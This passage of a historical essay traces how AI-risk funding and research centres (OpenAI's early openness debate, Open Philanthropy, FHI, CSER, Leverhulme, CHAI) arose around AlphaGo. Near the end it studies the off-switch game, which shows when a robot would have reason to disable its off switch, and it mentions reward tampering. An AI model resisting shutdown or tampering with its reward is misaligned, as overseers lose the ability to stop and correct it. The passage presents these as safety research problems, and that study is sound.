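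Musk forwarded the message to his co-founders, and Sutskever replied within the hour. He said the objection was about a "hard takeoff", in which AI improves too fast for anyone to react. If safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, he wrote, publishing everything would make it easy for someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware to build the unsafe kind. He didn't dispute this, and wrote that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. "Open" meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but it was "totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing everything was still the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment. Musk agreed with Sutskever's email, replying "Yup."

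OpenAI's founders had therefore privately accepted the main objection to openness within a month of the launch. Their plan depended on recognising when to stop publishing. That could work if AI improved gradually, but in a hard takeoff they might get no warning, and others would already have the research OpenAI had published. The exchange also shows that much of OpenAI's early openness was meant to attract researchers, who generally like to publish their work.

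### Did AlphaGo change OpenAI?

AlphaGo's public results can't have caused OpenAI's founding, because Altman proposed the laboratory more than four months before AlphaGo beat Fan Hui. Sutskever and Musk may have heard early about DeepMind's work on Go, but neither mentions it in the published emails about the founding. The plan also came from Altman, whose blog posts give other reasons for concern about AI.

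DeepMind itself had far more influence than AlphaGo. Altman wanted someone other than Google to build AGI first, and Musk defined the new laboratory as DeepMind's opposite. Without DeepMind, Google would still have had a strong team in Google Brain, so Altman might have made a similar proposal. But the rivalry would have been less personal, and Musk might have offered less.

AlphaGo could still have affected OpenAI after the launch. The best evidence is a group of emails from February 2016, between the *Nature* paper and the match against Lee Sedol. In an email of 19 February, which OpenAI (2024) later published, Musk wrote that DeepMind's chance of creating a "deep mind" was rising every year and would probably pass 10% within two or three years. He urged his colleagues to "redouble our efforts" to hire the best people, and wanted OpenAI to achieve something significant within six to nine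 months.

Two days later Brockman asked Musk for advice on pay. OpenAI was making its first round of full-time offers since the launch, typically $175,000 in salary and a $125,000 bonus, while Facebook was paying one candidate $800,000 a year. "Let's go higher," Musk replied on 22 February. He wrote that OpenAI would either get the best people in the world or "get whipped by Deepmind". DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", he wrote, and was "obviously making major progress".

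Musk wrote this 26 days after DeepMind announced AlphaGo and 16 days before the first game against Lee. AlphaGo was by far DeepMind's most famous recent result, so he was probably thinking of it at least partly. But he didn't name it in the published text of either email, and two passages of the 19 February message are blacked out.

It is harder to show that AlphaGo changed what OpenAI did. Brockman raised the question of pay because he had offers to make, and he used salaries at Facebook, Google, DeepMind and Apple for comparison. The founders had already raised pay in December because of DeepMind's reported counteroffers. Musk's fear wasn't new either. In February he complained of DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy", nearly repeating what he had written in November when he proposed the name Freemind.

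OpenAI's budget is slightly better evidence that AlphaGo had an effect. In February 2016 Altman told Musk that OpenAI would need more money than he had planned for, because of salaries in the field and how fast Musk wanted to grow. Musk agreed to give $20 million a year for three years, with $10 million a year from Altman and $5 million from others. AlphaGo may have helped increase this budget if it made Musk more impatient. But salaries were high because of wider competition for deep learning researchers, and Musk had promised the previous November to cover any shortfall in a much larger sum.

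Sutskever reacted more calmly. He replied to Musk ten hours after the email of 19 February. Researchers couldn't yet build human-level AI, he wrote, because they lacked key ideas, and those came from top people. He added that large computer clusters helped but mattered less. He thought OpenAI could produce a "conventionally significant" result within Musk's timetable, simply because its existing staff were so good.

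OpenAI's stated goals also stayed the same after the match. On 21 March 2016, six days after the last game, Brockman checked with Musk about some answers for *Wired*. He planned to say that OpenAI would give away its research in the short term but might later hold back a dangerous technology, much as Sutskever had suggested in January. In April, when Musk wanted a recent example of AI turning bad, he chose a Microsoft chatbot. His choice suggests that the match hadn't become his main argument for concern, although AlphaGo would have been a strange example because it had harmed nobody.

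The rivalry eventually put pressure on OpenAI's structure. In December 2016 Musk wrote to colleagues at his company Neuralink that DeepMind was moving very fast, and that making OpenAI a non-profit might have been a mistake because it reduced the sense of urgency. On 12 July 2017 Sutskever emailed Musk and Brockman about computing power, which he now considered much more important than in February 2016. He wrote that DeepMind had rented 5,000 GPUs from Google Brain for AlphaGo. He wanted OpenAI to expand from 600 GPUs to 5,000, arguing that hardware had limited past AI breakthroughs and that Google and Facebook had far more of it.

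## Why did Open Philanthropy begin to fund work on AI risk?

Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, at first criticised the best-known group working on AI risk but later made the subject one of his organisation's main priorities. Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell, a charity evaluator he and Elie Hassenfeld started in 2007, and it advised Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna on their giving. Karnofsky published his reasoning before, during and after his change of mind, so this is the best-documented case of a funder deciding to take up AI risk.

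### The objections of 2012

Karnofsky first heard about AI risk in 2007, from people who admired Eliezer Yudkowsky's work. In June 2010, he wrote on the GiveWell blog (2010) that AI carried enormous risks and benefits, and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject. But he didn't think giving to MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, would do much good.

Karnofsky (2012) set out his reasons at length in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. The institute hoped to work out how to give a very powerful machine goals that suit people. Karnofsky thought that switching on such a machine would still be more than 90% likely to end in disaster, because its safety would rest on a complicated theory that nobody had been able to test. He also thought it more than 90% likely that AI would develop in a way that made the theory irrelevant.

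Karnofsky's most original objection was that advanced AI might not need goals at all. He distinguished "tools" from "agents". Both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the available data. An agent then takes that action, while a tool displays it with its likely effects and some alternatives, so that a person can decide what to do. Google Maps is a tool in this sense. It scores possible routes and shows the best one, but it is not designed to make drivers take that route, by deception or otherwise.

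Karnofsky believed that almost all existing software worked as a tool or easily could. If someone built AGI this way, he thought, people could inspect its reasoning, test it safely and even ask it how to build a safe agent. He argued that the institute's focus on agents encouraged a more dangerous approach than ordinary software development.

One reply Karnofsky had heard was that AGI would probably come from a program rewriting its own code, which would turn it into an agent. He answered that a tool could improve itself for a set number of rounds and then stop. Another reply was that people would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. He thought anyone that reckless would also ignore a theory of safe goals. Yudkowsky had argued some years earlier that even a machine that only answers questions needs goals to decide how to think, but Karnofsky found this argument vague.

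He also had doubts about the institute itself, which had lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, when its annual budget was $541,080. Above all, he thought that an organisation with such important claims should have won more impressive supporters. Its best-known backers were the investor Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and Karnofsky suspected that neither agreed with its specific views. He rejected the argument that stakes this high justify a donation even if the chance of success is tiny. But he called reducing the risk of human extinction a promising cause in general, and said he would investigate it further.

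### How Karnofsky changed his mind

Karnofsky later explained that his main question had been why so few computer scientists spoke of the danger if it was real. In 2012 he assumed that they had good counterarguments and weren't bothering to reply to the institute. His best guess was that they had something like the tool–agent distinction in mind. Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years* describes how he gave up this view. He summarised it on the organisation's blog in September 2016.

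He began to have doubts after moving to San Francisco in 2013, where he met more people who worked on AI. Their colleagues seemed uninterested in AI risk or afraid of looking foolish, but didn't necessarily have reasons for dismissing it. In January 2014 his staff began a brief investigation. Over the next few months they interviewed three senior computer scientists: Tom Mitchell, Stuart Russell and Thomas Dietterich.

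The staff disagreed about how promising AI risk was as a cause. *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas* (Berger 2014) ranked AI third among the areas of catastrophic risk worth funding, behind biosecurity (protection against pandemics and biological weapons) and research on cooling the planet artificially. Alexander Berger was inclined to defer to most AI researchers, who didn't seem worried about powerful autonomous machines. Karnofsky added a note that he was substantially more optimistic about the cause. He guessed that researchers were neglecting a problem they could usefully work on, and hoped to make it a priority if he was right.

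Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out the next month, and Karnofsky called its publication and reception "the most dramatic update" to his view of the experts. He had skimmed it beforehand and thought it made much the same case as MIRI, only more clearly, so he expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. Instead, public figures praised it, and Russell agreed that value alignment was a real problem. Karnofsky read the criticisms and found them unconvincing. None of the AI researchers he read used his tool argument, so it could hardly explain their earlier silence. Friends in the field told him that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues.

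He paused the investigation to wait for the Puerto Rico conference of January 2015, which Howie Lempel and Jacob Steinhardt attended for Open Philanthropy. His colleagues' reports and the open letter that followed the conference convinced him that experts had no strong unstated argument against worrying, though he didn't read the letter as an endorsement of Bostrom. By early 2015 he had concluded that no academic field was responsible for the question, and that nobody had clearly thought about it more than Bostrom and MIRI's staff.

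Karnofsky ranked technical progress below all this, but it weakened his tool argument. Reinforcement learning seemed to make agents easier to build than tools, and deep learning made it very hard to see how a program reached its answers. DeepMind's Atari player, for example, learned to score possible moves by acting. It could in principle display those scores and let a person choose, but they don't explain why one move is better than another. Karnofsky still thought tools might work, but he had become less confident.

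His account makes sense of the timing, but he can be criticised for how he treated expert opinion. His colleagues admitted in GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) that they didn't know whether signatories of the open letter were worried about losing control of AI. If the signatories were worried, the staff took that as a reason for concern. If they weren't, the staff took their signatures as a sign that they hadn't thought about the question, which was also a reason for concern, so the letter could only strengthen the case. In their defence, the staff had looked hard for a good opposing argument and had approached senior computer scientists to find one. A convincing objection could still have changed their minds, though experts' lack of interest no longer could.

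### Was the field still neglected?

Open Philanthropy chose causes by their importance, neglectedness and tractability, meaning how much good extra work could do. By March 2015 it considered AI risk highly important, but Elon Musk had just promised FLI $10 million. Karnofsky feared that whatever had persuaded him had also persuaded other donors, so the cause was no longer neglected. That month, Open Philanthropy ranked AI below biosecurity in its plans, and its staff thought the field was too small to need a full-time specialist.

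Open Philanthropy tested the worry by following FLI's grant competition closely. Lempel read the first-round applications with help from Dario Amodei, and they found that the $6 million available would not fund every promising proposal. Around May, Open Philanthropy told FLI to expect at least $1 million more. Its representatives joined the review panel's meeting in June, and it then decided to contribute $1,186,000.

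Open Philanthropy's write-up of the grant also describes a problem with the schedule for Musk's money, which had to go out evenly at $2 million a year for three years. If any projects lasted only one or two years, it would be almost impossible to spend the full amount. The extra grant removed this problem. The write-up also says that there were significantly fewer very strong proposals than FLI had first estimated. The competition therefore showed that good researchers wanted more money than Musk had offered, but not that the field could use an unlimited amount.

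By September, interest in AI risk was growing so quickly that the staff thought the field might call for a specialist. They hired Daniel Dewey on a trial basis to survey it. Growth had at first seemed like a reason to stay out, since others might do the work, but it also meant there were more people and projects to fund.

OpenAI's launch also affected Open Philanthropy's decision. In May 2016, Karnofsky wrote in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that Musk was now concentrating his time and much of his funding on OpenAI. Karnofsky knew of no other private donor giving on a similar scale to reduce AI risk. He still had some doubt, because well-funded laboratories might end up doing all the useful work themselves.

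### The case Karnofsky made in May 2016

Karnofsky published the full argument in two posts on 6 May 2016. In the first, he set out a more detailed definition of transformative AI, which any of three developments would meet:

- AI that could do all the necessary work of human scientists, without help, in developing a technology that brings about a change as large as the industrial revolution.
- AI that could do the tasks behind most of the world's full-time jobs, or more than half of its total wages, at roughly what people would cost.
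- AI used for something like surveillance or weapons that becomes powerful enough to cause such a change itself.

Under this definition, an AI system could be transformative without matching people at everything. A program that excelled at scientific research but couldn't hold a conversation might qualify. Karnofsky therefore thought there were more ways to build transformative AI than to build AGI, which helped make an early date more plausible.

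He estimated at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. He was fairly confident that a completely thorough investigation would give at least that figure, and highly confident it would give at least 1%. For comparison, he gave no more than a 5% chance that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat by the same date.

Karnofsky had looked first at surveys and trends, but didn't rely on them much. In the survey he considered most useful, by Müller and Bostrom, leading researchers' median date for a 10% chance of human-level AI was 2024. He suspected most of them had answered off the cuff. Judging by trends in computing power, computers might soon match the brain's processing power, or already did, but this was little help in predicting what AI would be able to do.

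Karnofsky gave more weight to long discussions with his technical advisers, Amodei, Chris Olah and Steinhardt. With three other young researchers, they listed "core open problems", kinds of reasoning that people could do and AI couldn't, and considered how researchers might solve each one. It wasn't clear that the list was very long, and many of the problems might have overlapping solutions or be solved by further work on deep learning. None clearly required decades of trial and error, although some, such as learning without labelled examples, might prove very hard. The group's combined estimates pointed to a chance of 10% or more. Karnofsky thought one to three further breakthroughs as general as deep learning might be enough.

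Readers couldn't check most of this, because the list was unpublished and the conversations were private. Karnofsky said so, and didn't expect the post to convince people who lacked his access to researchers. He said his estimate would have been lower if the list of problems had been longer and more varied, if his advisers had been more pessimistic, or if surveys had pointed to much later dates.

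In the second post, Karnofsky discussed the risks of transformative AI. People might misuse it, or a machine might cause a catastrophe by pursuing a badly specified goal. He didn't think a catastrophic accident was very likely, partly because he expected people to take precautions. But even after allowing for the 90% chance that transformative AI wouldn't arrive within 20 years, he thought the stakes were higher than in any American policy issue he had considered.

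His biggest reservation had long been that future AI would differ so much from current systems that early safety work would be useless. The 20-year estimate weakened this objection, because methods have less time to change if transformative AI arrives soon. His conversations about technical problems had also persuaded him that there was useful work to do regardless of when it arrived. One such problem was how to stop a system trained by reward from tampering with its reward signal.

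### Can a funder rely on its friends?

Karnofsky acknowledged that he might be in an "echo chamber". His three main advisers were friends, all early in their careers, and they had influenced the decision at several points. Amodei and Steinhardt joined him at a meeting about MIRI's strategy in 2013, according to Coefficient Giving's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Steinhardt went to Puerto Rico for him, and Amodei helped assess FLI's applicants. In June 2016, researchers from Google, OpenAI and two universities, four of them Karnofsky's friends and advisers, published a list of safety problems. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Karnofsky (2016) recommended the list as a guide to the research he most wanted to fund.

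The staff had similar connections. Dewey had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and FLI, and was an associate of MIRI. Luke Muehlhauser ran the Singularity Institute when Karnofsky criticised it in 2012, and read a draft of the criticism. In 2015 he joined Karnofsky's staff, where he reviewed the evidence on when advanced AI might arrive. Karnofsky shared a house with another colleague, Nick Beckstead, who had come from the Future of Humanity Institute. Karnofsky thought his changing social circle had played a relatively minor part in his change of mind. But if these people shared a mistaken assumption, he might have heard it from several of them and taken their agreement as confirmation.

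He replied that he knew of no other group both expert in current AI and willing to spend so long on such speculative work. He thought that ignoring its conclusions because its members were his friends would mean discarding his best information. He also looked for critics. By May 2016 his team had asked to talk to 35 AI researchers outside its circle, and 25 had agreed. About three-quarters of the 25 were tenure-track academics or senior researchers at companies. The team met fewer strong sceptics than it had expected, and most of those with a view broadly supported its plans.

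These conversations are some evidence that people in the field didn't find Karnofsky's plans absurd, but much weaker evidence for the 10% estimate. Most of the researchers hadn't spent much time on AI risk, and a few prominent people whom the team expected to be highly sceptical declined to talk. The estimate is best read as the considered opinion of a small, well-informed and closely connected group.

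### Did AlphaGo affect the decision?

The table sets Open Philanthropy's main steps beside AlphaGo's two public dates.

| Date | Status of AI risk at Open Philanthropy |
|---|---|
| June 2014 | Third among catastrophic risks for Berger, but higher for Karnofsky |
| March 2015 | Highly important, but behind biosecurity and without a full-time specialist |
| August 2015 | First grant |
| September 2015 | Joint top priority among catastrophic risks, with a full-time hire under consideration |
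| *27 January 2016* | *DeepMind publishes AlphaGo* |
| *9–15 March 2016* | *AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol* |
| 29 April 2016 | Major priority for the whole organisation |

Open Philanthropy decided to fund AI risk before AlphaGo, but it may have decided to give the cause so much attention only afterward. In September 2015 the staff were still considering a specialist. By April 2016, they planned for Dewey to work on the cause full-time and for Karnofsky and Beckstead to give it significant time. The staff based this plan on investigations "over the last few months", a period that includes the publication of the *Nature* paper and probably the match.

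Karnofsky gave AlphaGo very little weight in his written reasons. In the first May post, he doubted that the result was surprising and allowed only that deep learning seemed to have made a major contribution to beating top humans in one more field. He mentioned AlphaGo once more, as an example of a program whose play people had called creative. In the second post, he used DeepMind's Atari player, not AlphaGo, to explain how a system might go wrong. He didn't mention AlphaGo in his long account of how he changed his mind, although he published it six months after the match.

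Other technical results probably influenced the decision more than AlphaGo did. Karnofsky wrote that he "significantly changed" his mind during 2015 about how soon to expect transformative AI, and that this made the cause more appealing. He didn't say which results persuaded him, but the Atari paper appeared in *Nature* that year, and image and speech recognition improved greatly. His advisers might also have heard rumours about DeepMind's unpublished work on Go, but no dated document suggests that they did.

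Karnofsky also wrote that if he hadn't believed in a nontrivial chance of transformative AI within 20 years, AI risk would probably still have been one of Open Philanthropy's causes, but not such a high priority. By his account, then, he took up AI risk because he discovered that experts had no good answer to Bostrom, and recent progress in AI mainly affected how much effort the cause received.

Those two influences aren't fully separate. AI researchers may have taken *Superintelligence* more seriously because their own systems had started to work so well. If so, deep learning helped create the reception that impressed Karnofsky, even though he gave deep learning a smaller role in his own account.

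### The first grants

Open Philanthropy's first grant for AI risk was $1,186,000 for FLI's competition, which Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute — Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction* dates to August 2015. A year later, it granted $5,555,550 for CHAI, Russell's new centre at Berkeley. Lifeboat Foundation's *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) puts the total up to that autumn at around $7.5 million, all but about $750,000 of which came from these two grants.

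Open Philanthropy's funding for AI risk was modest for a major priority. For 2016, it aimed to recommend at least $10 million each for biosecurity, criminal justice reform and farm animal welfare, but it set no such target for AI. Karnofsky saw few AI projects that were ready for funding, so he committed senior staff time instead, hoping to find better opportunities later.

The grants Open Philanthropy recommended across all causes also grew, from less than $20 million in 2015 to more than $100 million in 2016, according to Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017*. Its staff had roughly doubled in the year to April 2016, and after a year spent mostly on hiring, it had decided to concentrate on making grants. Its spending on AI risk would therefore probably have increased in 2016 even if nothing had changed in AI that year.

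## How did university centres on AI risk come about?

Most of Open Philanthropy's early money for AI risk went to CHAI, a new university centre at Berkeley. Universities had already been hosting such work for more than a decade. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) opened in 2005, and CSER grew out of a conversation in 2011, a year before deep learning's first great success in image recognition, so AlphaGo can't have prompted either. The Leverhulme Centre and CHAI both opened in the second half of 2016, after AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol, so their opening dates don't rule out its influence.

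### A three-year project at Oxford

FHI began with money from James Martin, an information technology entrepreneur who gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005. According to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Bostrom heard that Martin wanted to fund research about the future and made his case to the university's fundraisers. A small part of the gift paid for a few researchers for three years.

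According to Sandberg's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), the institute (FHI) at first worked mainly on the ethics of human enhancement, and sometimes took on less relevant research to pay its bills. In 2009 Bostrom began a book about threats to humanity's existence, and its chapter on AI kept growing until it became *Superintelligence*. FHI held its first conference on AI in January 2011, with Hassabis among the speakers, and circulated an early manuscript of the book there. It then hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey to work on technical AI safety. FHI therefore began turning to AI before the ImageNet result of 2012. Sandberg attributes the shift to Bostrom finding the problem much deeper than he had expected.

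FHI received most of its money after 2016. Up to then it had received about £4.4 million from the Oxford Martin School, private donors and the reinsurance company Amlin. Sandberg dates the substantial increase in funding to the success of *Superintelligence*. FHI researchers won $1.8 million in FLI's 2015 competition, before AlphaGo played Fan Hui. The largest grants came from Open Philanthropy, which gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. AlphaGo could have affected these grants only by influencing Open Philanthropy, which had already taken up AI risk by 2015.

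### Why Tallinn wanted a university

The Future of Life Institute published Tallinn's talk for the Puerto Rico conference, in which he explained why he had co-founded CSER. In March 2009 he spent four hours with Yudkowsky in a Californian café and became convinced that the argument for AI risk deserved serious attention. But Yudkowsky belonged to neither industry nor academia, and hardly anyone influential was listening. Tallinn concluded that many people judge an argument by the reputation of whoever makes it, so this one needed more reputable supporters.

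In an article on CSER's website, Huw Price recalled that Tallinn, who shared his taxi in Copenhagen, thought he was as likely to die in an AI accident as from heart disease or cancer. Price invited Tallinn to Cambridge and introduced him to Martin Rees, then the master of Trinity College. Tallinn thought that the university's name and a distinguished advisory board largely solved the reputational problem. He joked that CSER's main contribution was an answer to the question "existential risks? says who?"

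CSER also drew on FHI's experience, since its first executive director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, had been FHI's administrator. Tallinn had hoped that rivalry between Oxford and Cambridge would motivate both groups, but he found that the researchers got along too well to become rivals.

### The Leverhulme Centre opens

CSER's staff developed the bid for the Leverhulme Centre, which won £10 million from the Leverhulme Trust in December 2015. The centre opened on 19 October 2016, just over 22 months after the Trust announced its competition. At that pace, a centre first thought of on the last day of the Lee Sedol match would have opened in January 2018.

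The Leverhulme Centre's remit was broader than existential risk. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that safe and beneficial AI would be at its core, but that it would also study nearer-term problems, such as autonomous weapons, and different kinds of intelligence. Bostrom would lead the researchers taking part at Oxford, Murray Shanahan those at Imperial College London, and Russell those at Berkeley. The centre planned seven projects for its first three years, including one on trust and transparency and another on regulating autonomous weapons. At the launch, the AI pioneer Margaret Boden, one of the centre's advisers, warned about dangers from AI's limitations when people use it uncritically, whereas Bostrom worried about machines that are too capable.

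The award announcement hadn't mentioned Go, but by the opening the game had become an obvious example of progress in AI. Stephen Hawking told the audience that self-driving cars and a computer's victory at Go were "signs of what is to come", according to the transcript in the University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity*. The university's news story also quoted the remark, but with "a computer game winning" instead of "a computer winning".

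The AlphaGo match changed the examples used in the centre's launch publicity, but not the argument. Hawking kept the self-driving cars from his 2014 newspaper article, replaced its other examples with Go, and repeated its central warning. He traced the centre back to that earlier call for research and said he was glad someone had listened.

There is less evidence about AlphaGo's effect on recruitment. The organisers had set the hiring timetable before the match, with about ten research posts to fill. AlphaGo could have attracted more or better applicants, but no published account of the hiring shows that it did. Ó hÉigeartaigh expected the ten-year grant to help recruitment because it would let talented people build lasting careers in the field.

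### How Russell came to the problem

Russell asked in his 1994 textbook what would happen if AI succeeded. In the late 1990s he ran a workshop called "The Big Picture" and came away with the impression that most of his colleagues weren't interested in the long-term effects of their work. He gave the keynote at a conference FHI hosted in September 2013, and by February 2014 he was on CSER's advisory board.

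GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014), a summary by the charity evaluator's staff, is the most useful dated record of Russell's thinking. He told them that the case for putting off the question of AI risk was weaker than it had been five or ten years earlier. He pointed to rapid progress in many areas of AI and the billions companies could earn from small improvements, but named no single result.

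Russell thought researchers neglected the risk partly because they associated it with science fiction and took it as an attack on their field. They also lacked a technical framework for studying it. He planned to take about a dozen researchers on a retreat for a week or two, spend a few years publishing a framework and some results, and then ask government funders for a full programme. He thought governments were unlikely to fund the work before the framework existed.

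At the end of the conversation, Russell suggested also consulting Bostrom, Shanahan, Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman. Horvitz and Selman later helped organise the Puerto Rico conference, Bostrom and Shanahan led parts of the Leverhulme Centre, and Selman joined CHAI. Russell therefore already knew much of the network behind the 2016 centres two years before the match.

Russell's main technical idea also dates from about then. *AI and Uncertainty* describes him riding the Paris Metro to a choir rehearsal one winter evening in 2014, listening to Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei*. It occurred to him that AI should support human experiences like this one, and that giving a machine a fixed objective was the wrong way to do this. Good stories about sudden insights deserve some caution, but this one is consistent with his interviews from the following year.

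In April 2015 he gave Quanta Magazine an example of how an incomplete objective could cause harm. A household robot finds the fridge empty and the children hungry, so it cooks the cat. He thought one or two such incidents would stop people buying robots, so companies had a strong financial reason to solve the problem.

That May, Russell listed some landmarks of AI in a talk at CSER. According to the writer Calum Chace, they included Deep Blue, Watson, video captioning, a robot that folds towels and DeepMind's Atari-playing program. No computer had yet beaten a professional at Go on equal terms. Russell also argued that safety should be part of ordinary AI research, pointing out that civil engineering has no separate group of specialists who make sure bridges stay up.

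### The grant for CHAI

Private donors moved faster than Russell had expected. By August 2016 he had several funders, which Open Philanthropy listed when it announced its grant. The figures for the other funders are approximate.

| Funder | Amount | Status in August 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| FLI | $340,000 | Awarded |
| DARPA, the US military's research agency | $280,000 | Awarded |
| Leverhulme Trust | $1.5 million over ten years | Awarded |
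| Open Philanthropy | $5,555,550 over five years | Awarded for CHAI |
| National Science Foundation | $7–10 million over ten years | Russell had applied |

Open Philanthropy's grant came to about $1.1 million a year, which was large for the field but didn't meet Russell's full budget. He thought the centre could spend $1.5–2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year.

Open Philanthropy mainly wanted to establish AI safety as an academic subject. It expected a centre to make the subject easier for curious researchers to discuss and learn about, and to give those already interested more time for it. It also expected a well-funded group at a major university to help other computer scientists see safety as part of their field. It had been studying how philanthropists build new fields, and had the impression that they very often fund academic centres.

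The funder also had a high opinion of Russell, whom it considered more focused on the risks of advanced AI than any mainstream academic of similar seniority it knew of. This suggests there were few candidates. It gave even odds that within two years CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of the funder's technical advisers.

Seven other professors joined Russell at the start. Pieter Abbeel, Anca Dragan and the psychologist Tom Griffiths were at Berkeley, Selman and Joseph Halpern at Cornell, and Michael Wellman and Satinder Singh Baveja at Michigan.

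Of the university centres, CHAI has the timing most consistent with AlphaGo having influenced its founding. Open Philanthropy had discussed supporting Russell several times before, but began concrete talks about a centre only after deciding to make AI risk a major priority for 2016. It announced that decision on 29 April, six weeks after the match. If the talks began around then, CHAI took about four months from plan to launch. Russell could set it up that quickly because he already had collaborators, smaller grants and a research programme.

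Neither Open Philanthropy's reasons for the grant nor Russell's launch statement mentioned AlphaGo. Russell quoted Bostrom, who called the work "the essential task of our age". CHAI's list of press coverage includes a Guardian article about risks more insidious than evil robots, and one from June about stopping robots from cooking cats. *Could artificial intelligence help humanity?* (Khan, 2016), in the Los Angeles Times, paired the launch with that of another Californian centre, which planned to use AI for social problems. AlphaGo may have made editors more interested in AI stories generally, but none of these headlines or opening paragraphs uses it to explain why Berkeley needed a centre.

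Russell said he hoped to find excellent doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers. Open Philanthropy thought long-term funding would help him recruit them, much as Ó hÉigeartaigh had argued for the Leverhulme Centre. A student excited by AlphaGo might well have applied to Berkeley, but could just as easily have gone there to make AI more capable as to work on its risks.

### Machines that are unsure what people want

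CHAI's best-known early research began before the centre did, with FLI's money. In the summer of 2016 the doctoral student Dylan Hadfield-Menell, with Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, published a method called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. It treats the relationship between a person and a robot as a game:

1. The person and the robot both score points for giving the person what she wants, but only she knows what that is.
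2. The robot starts with many guesses about her wants and assigns each a probability.
3. It watches what she does and raises the probability of the guesses that best explain her behaviour.
4. It acts on its current estimate, taking into account what it might still learn.

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person behaves as if nobody were watching. If a robot simply adopted its owner's goal of getting coffee, it might try to get coffee for itself. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the robot tries to get the coffee for its owner, and she has a reason to teach it. She might open every cupboard in turn to show the robot where things are, even though this slows down making the coffee.

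The same group then used this idea to study the off-switch problem in a November 2016 paper. A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to resist being switched off, but one that is unsure about the goal may have a reason to allow it.

Suppose a robot is considering an action that it thinks is equally likely to be worth +10 or −6 to its owner, while being switched off is worth 0. If it acts at once, the expected value is ½ × 10 + ½ × (−6) = 2. If it waits, and the owner allows the action only when it is good for her, the expected value is ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5. Waiting is better because her decision gives the robot information that it lacks. In general, where *U* is the value of the action to the owner and E is the average over the robot's uncertainty,

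E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0)

The left side is the value of leaving the choice to an owner who never makes mistakes, and the right side is the best the robot can do alone.

The result depends heavily on the owner's judgement. If she makes the wrong choice with probability *p*, waiting is worth 5 − 8*p* in this example, and once *p* is above 3/8, the robot does better by ignoring her and acting. The result also depends on the robot's uncertainty. If it is certain that the action is good, it gains nothing by waiting, and even a small chance that the owner will choose wrongly gives it a reason to disable the switch. A machine that learns quickly might become certain, perhaps wrongly, while people still need to be able to stop it.

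CHAI's first research topics included human inconsistency and trade-offs between people. Russell had told Quanta that machines might do nothing where people's values conflict, but admitted that this could be difficult. He also wanted mathematical proof that an AI system would be safe, and gave a talk titled *Provably Beneficial AI* (Russell, 2017). He knew of a serious obstacle, because Alan Turing had shown that no program can predict whether every other program will eventually stop. If a machine could rewrite itself into any program, nobody could prove that all its future versions would be safe. Russell hoped that real machines would change in more limited ways.

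None of this research depended on AlphaGo. The off-switch argument, for example, applies to any machine that chooses actions by their expected value, whether or not it uses deep learning.

### What became of the centres

The Future of Humanity Institute, part of Oxford's philosophy faculty, grew to around 40 staff just before the pandemic. Its £13.3 million grant from Open Philanthropy in 2018 was then the largest donation in the faculty's history. Much of the money went unspent because the faculty had little capacity to process new appointments and then stopped them. According to the institute's closing statement, the faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024.

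FHI's staff blamed bureaucracy. They invented a unit of work called "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails, the number it took to get one small, already approved grant into their account. A donor offered money to expand an FHI project that forecast the spread of COVID-19, but the expansion never happened, partly because the university's rules made it too hard to pay outside software engineers.

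Some former colleagues thought FHI was also at fault. Ough quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its programme for young researchers, resigned in 2021 and told Bostrom that he had put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Sandberg concedes that FHI put too little effort into university politics. The faculty's chair declined to comment and the university gave only a brief general statement, so most of what is known comes from FHI's side.

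Oxford had let Bostrom study an unfashionable subject for years under its name, and Tallinn later sought the same kind of respectability at Cambridge. But the faculty controlled appointments, and a rich donor couldn't change that. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director of FHI, told Ough that the faculty valued papers in prestigious journals while FHI valued ideas that could improve the world. FHI also employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers.

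CHAI probably fitted its university better than FHI did. Most of its founders were computer scientists in computer science departments, who trained doctoral students and published at their field's usual conferences. In 2026 CHAI was still inviting applicants and donors on its website. FHI's largest team, which worked on AI governance, left Oxford in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions and became an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI.

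## How did safety teams form inside AI laboratories?

CHAI and the Oxford and Cambridge centres studied AI from outside the companies that built the most capable systems. By the middle of 2017, DeepMind and OpenAI each employed a few researchers to work on AI safety. Three researchers at Google Brain, Google's other deep learning laboratory, had also helped write an influential list of safety problems. If AlphaGo inspired any safety team, it was most likely the one at DeepMind, which built the program. But DeepMind's founders were interested in AI risk years before AlphaGo.

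### What DeepMind's founders believed

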